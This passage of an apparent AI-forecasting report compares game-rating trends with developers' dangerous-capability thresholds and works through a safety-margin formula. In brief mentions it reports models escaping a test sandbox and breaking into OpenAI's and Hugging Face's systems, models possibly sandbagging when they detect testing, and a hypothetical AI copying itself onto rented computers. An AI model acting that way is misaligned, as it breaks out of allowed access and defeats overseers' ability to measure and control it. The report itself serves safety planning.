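| Cotra: longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 40 hours by November |
| Epoch AI: index score of a record model in mid-November 2026 | September 2026 | 168 (164.5 to 174) | 174 |

Epoch AI expected its range to contain the next record with 90% probability, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that range. Both forecasts for late 2026 were too low, although they used good data and covered less than a year. The two errors are not independent, because the same faster progress would raise both measures.

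### Which measures were predictable, and for whom

The index was the easiest to predict over short periods. For nearly two years, extending its trend line by a few months would have given an error of about two months at most. The error then grew to five months for Claude Fable 5.2. Over longer periods, a change of method could make the error several times larger, as in Go. Time horizons were predictable one year ahead to within a factor of about two. A forecaster could expect models to saturate a single benchmark within a few years, but a score near zero gave little indication of when scores would start to rise.

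Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they know how much compute the next model will use, can train small versions first, and can test the finished model before its release. Outsiders can only extrapolate from the record of published models. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it does not test every model, so the public record is also late and incomplete.

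Neither measure includes a rating for the best human. In chess, forecasters could see from Kasparov's rating how far a program had to go, and were uncertain only about when it would get there. Epoch AI's index includes no humans. METR's scale uses human working time, but a model that can complete tasks taking a newly hired programmer a week may still not match an experienced employee. Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison by giving six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

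## What game evidence supports in setting and watching dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers have no rating that marks where a model becomes dangerous. They describe in words the capability level that requires stronger safeguards, then judge each new model against that description.

### How developers define their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon of this kind without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists such work would otherwise require. The policy has no separate threshold for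 cyberattacks.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, if developers would normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase.

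OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), if it meets either of two conditions:

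- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
- Given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works on the same principle. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe the framework's capability thresholds as triggers for stronger security and tighter deployment controls.

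Few of these definitions include numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

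Low scores are unsurprising because aviation has had decades to develop its standards. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the new version still doesn't specify how much help with a weapon counts as significant, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details of the tests it will use. The main exception is its threshold for AI research, which specifies a fivefold limit on cost and a doubled pace of progress.

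Anthropic has also become less specific about when it tests. Its first policy called for a full assessment after every three months of improvements made after training. In 2024 the company extended this to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the shorter interval left too little time for thorough tests. The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. The current policy requires a report on model risks every three to six months, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable or dangerous.

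The first policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the company has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It reasons that if one developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

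### Cyber ability and how much warning developers had

Cyber ability has the clearest published measurements. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If the exercise were an opponent with a fixed rating, the models would have gained about 373 Elo points in three months, or 124 a month. The leading chess programs on the Swedish list gained 54 points a year. Two results can't establish a trend, but the gain is large.

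OpenAI expected the trend to continue. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability, and by August 2026 it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at that level.

The next level came with much less notice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so some of that work had begun without adequate protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the US government it would delay the release.

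OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. By then, OpenAI had started rewriting its framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring uses about 20% of compute.

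Anthropic gave a similarly short warning about its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the company's statements across successive versions of an investor prospectus. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later, it announced that it had, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

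| Threshold | Developer's warning | Developer's finding | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | About a month |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | By August 2026 | Up to eight months |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 25 days, with the model already in internal use |
| Anthropic, AI research | November 2, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | Eight days |

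Developers foresaw some threshold crossings, usually weeks ahead. None of their warnings gave a date, so they are hard to score as forecasts. OpenAI's warning about High cyber capability was the most useful, because it was based on a rising score and left months to prepare.

Anthropic's announcement also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August the company had reported that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than 2, the threshold. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the same figures and thought the threshold might already have been crossed by July 15, although most of the researchers involved thought it probably hadn't been. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn a ninefold yearly increase into a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold, and no existing measure of AI progress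 is precise enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold.

### Measuring distance from a threshold

Levy could draw his trend line for chess because he had ratings for programs that were still far too weak to beat the champion. A pass-or-fail test for a dangerous ability gives the same result until the ability appears. Testers can get graded results by using tasks at many levels of difficulty, or by recording how much human help a model needs and how much each success costs.

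Low success rates also matter because attempts can be repeated, and testers who treat a 1% success rate as a failure can miss this risk. A model that breaks into a system in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to them.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for a graded measure that all developers could share. OpenAI suggests judging when a model has reached a threshold by using perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare over time, but it is a form of training loss, and loss was a poor guide to strength in the experiments with game-playing networks. It may track general progress but fail to show when a model learns to find software flaws.

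### A worked safety margin

With a graded measure, a developer can calculate how far below a threshold to begin building safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. The margin has to cover four things:

1. The model may improve between one test and the next.
2. It will improve further while the developer builds the safeguards.
3. The test may underestimate its ability.
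4. Progress may jump above the trend.

As a formula,

margin = rate × (test interval + building time) + measurement error + jump allowance

Suppose models gain 30 points a month on a scale like Elo's. The developer tests every 3 months, needs 4 months to build safeguards, and allows for an error of 40 points and a jump equal to six months of progress. Then

margin = 30 × (3 + 4) + 40 + 30 × 6 = 430 points

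The developer should start building safeguards when the measured score comes within 430 points of the threshold, about 14 months before the trend would reach it. If the test is accurate and no jump occurs, the safeguards will be ready 7 to 10 months early. The developer accepts finishing early in order to be protected if the test is wrong or a jump occurs.

The inputs are all illustrative, but some can be compared with experience. Anthropic's reporting interval is three to six months. Building times vary widely. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, while Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company took seven and a half months to develop a better way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons.

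| Change to the example | Margin in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 14 |
| Tests every month | 370 | 12 |
| Tests every six months | 520 | 17 |
| Seven and a half months to build safeguards | 535 | 18 |
| Progress of 60 points a month | 820 | 14 |
| Jump allowance of four years | 1,690 | 56 |

The jump allowance is the hardest to choose. The largest jump on the Swedish chess list equaled about four years of progress, and AlphaGo's was about the same by one estimate, so a six-month allowance would have covered neither. Six months fits the record of general AI models better, since the largest departure from the recent trend on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2, was five months ahead.

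A lasting speedup could also use up the allowance. With no jump and the full 40-point error, the 430-point margin covers progress up to about 1.9 times as fast as expected. Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024 from 6 points a year to 14, a factor of 2.3.

Few developers would start building safeguards almost five years early in case of a jump like AlphaGo's. A developer that is prepared to stop can manage with a smaller margin, because it can hold back a model that turns out stronger than expected. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive may extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. Stopping works only if the developer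 tests a model before using it widely, and it doesn't prevent competitors from continuing.

The sixfold compute buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 can be roughly converted into rating points. In the chess and Go records, ten times the compute went with a gain of about 240 points, so six times the compute would add about 190. At the 500 points per tenfold increase that Jones measured in Hex, it would add about 390. Both figures are below 430, and which one applies depends on a slope that nobody has measured for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's doubts about setting a number were therefore reasonable, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's buffer is large enough.

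The margin also affects which tests are useful. If the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, a model 430 points below it succeeds about 8% of the time. At the 124 points a month implied by the capture-the-flag scores, the same formula gives a margin of about 1,650 points and a success rate below 0.01%. The developer would have to begin work while the model was failing every task, and would need easier tasks, on which success rates were already rising, to see the threshold approaching.

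### Testing with more compute

On AlphaGo's larger machines, each doubling of hardware added about 54 points. If an AI model gained at that rate, testers who used a hundredth of an attacker's compute would underestimate it by about 360 points, which is most of the 430-point margin.

Cyberattacks are well suited to extra compute because a program can try many approaches and check whether each one works. OpenAI linked the rising risk to models' ability to work on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier.

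Anthropic once told its testers to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's full ability. In 2024 it replaced the fixed share with a requirement to match the effort it expects from a potential attacker. The new standard is better in principle, but testers have to guess what a wealthy attacker would spend, and a few years later the same money buys more.

Running a test at several compute budgets, as experimenters did with chess programs, would show how quickly success rises with compute and whether it has started to level off. A single test, even at a large budget, would not show this. If success is still climbing steeply at the largest budget, the measured score is only a lower limit on the model's capability.

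### Watching for new methods and new spending

In chess and Go, the worst extrapolation errors came from new methods and bigger budgets, which outsiders saw only afterward. Developers know their own plans, but they can still notice a change too late. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Test scores measure finished models, so by the time enough scores show a steeper trend, the research behind those models is done. For AI research, Anthropic's policy lets the company act on expected progress, which avoids some of this delay. But METR notes that it couldn't publish forecasts for future models because of the company's redactions, so outsiders can't check them.

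Progress from one model to the next has also been uneven. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic described one internal model as a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could find severe software flaws automatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

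A developer could therefore treat a new training method or a large increase in spending as a reason to test immediately, ahead of schedule. It should also widen the jump allowance until it has results from several models trained the new way. For outside observers, Sarma and colleagues recommend following many indicators in real time, because annual assessments could be too slow. They think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is the share of AI research done by AI. AI companies are in the best position to measure that share.

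### How crossed thresholds spread to cheaper systems

Abilities spread to cheap systems faster in general AI than they did in chess. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that smaller, cheaper models often match the abilities of expensive ones in less than a year. Many of these smaller models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If the same delay applies to cyber ability, such models could reach Astra's level by about September 2027.

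The safeguards on the first model would not carry over. A company can monitor a model's users, cut off access and correct mistakes while the model runs on its own computers, but Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model, for under $200.

Rules that depend on training compute also weaken over time. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If training methods improve as chess software did, models well below that limit will eventually have abilities that once required much more compute, so the limit would have to fall to keep covering those models.

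When one company crosses a capability threshold, others have a limited time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window", when defenders of computer systems can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have widespread access to the same ability.

How much the spread matters depends on whether attackers need the strongest models. A cheap model that can break into an unprotected hospital network is as dangerous for that purpose as an expensive one. Fogelson and colleagues' reasoning implies that many groups will eventually have such abilities, so controlling them would require cooperation from many developers or restrictions on hardware. But an attacker may always need one of the strongest models to break into a bank that keeps improving its defenses, and the danger would then come mainly from a few wealthy groups.

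### Where the comparison with games fails

Games have exact rules and definite results, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. Finding software flaws is fairly similar, because a computer can check whether an attack works, but making a biological weapon involves physical work that a model can't practice in software. Trends in cyber ability may therefore resemble trends in game ratings more closely than trends in biological weapons ability do.

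Unlike chess games, tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm themselves. In one set of cyber tests, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No responsible tester would ask a volunteer to finish and release a weapon to see whether a model had helped, so testers have to rely on questions and partial tasks, which leave out some of the difficulties of the real thing.

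Chess programs always try to win, but language models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes. If a model deliberately underperforms, the error term in the safety margin could be much larger than 40 points, and more tests would not reveal the extra error.

A model's danger also depends on the defenders. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability by success against well-protected systems, and the owners of those systems keep improving them, so the same model could meet the definition one year and fall short the next. Chess ratings also depend on the opponents, but those change slowly, while the publication of a new model can prompt security defenders to repair thousands of flaws within weeks. Sarma and colleagues advise judging new abilities by whether they change the balance between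 attackers and defenders.

Finally, dangerous-capability thresholds may have no measured human level to serve as a target. In chess, Kasparov's rating marked the point at which a program would become the strongest player. Nobody has a comparable rating for the point at which an undergraduate with a model could make a weapon, or at which the pace of AI research doubles. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its AI research threshold and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

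### Harms that do have a fixed threshold

Some harms fit the comparison with chess better than these objections suggest. The steps for producing a known chemical or biological agent don't change in response to a model, so the help a novice needs is roughly constant. Once a model can provide that help, further improvement may add little danger. Forecasters therefore have a fixed target, as in chess, and a score rising toward it is useful evidence even if the later consequences are hard to predict.

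The target's location is still uncertain. If experts disagree by 200 points about where a novice would succeed, a cautious developer has to add 200 points to the margin, increasing it from 430 to 630. Testing every month and having all safeguards ready in advance would together reduce the margin by 180, which is less than this uncertainty adds. For biological weapons, research into what stops novices may therefore be more useful than testing more often.

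### Preparing for more than one outcome

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should rely less on predicting which AI danger will come first. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms and were of little use against COVID-19.

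Thresholds partly avoid this problem, because a developer can commit to act when a model reaches a certain ability without knowing when that will be. But people can still disagree about whether the model has reached it, as METR and Anthropic's figures show, and the dispute can delay action. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest asking what a government would need in many different crises. If an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to shut down the computers.

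One study tried the method on four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that helps a small group seize power. For each, it used scenarios that differed in three ways to judge which government capabilities would help. The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. This result is tentative because the study covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. If it holds up, governments could start building these two capabilities before agreeing on how likely each danger is.

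Broad preparation still requires forecasts, because institutions take time to build and someone has to decide how early to begin. A short-range trend can help with that decision even when a date ten years away is guesswork. Sarma and colleagues propose reviewing plans when AI reaches observable milestones, such as completing, without human help, software projects that take people several weeks. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would go from one working week to two in less than four months.
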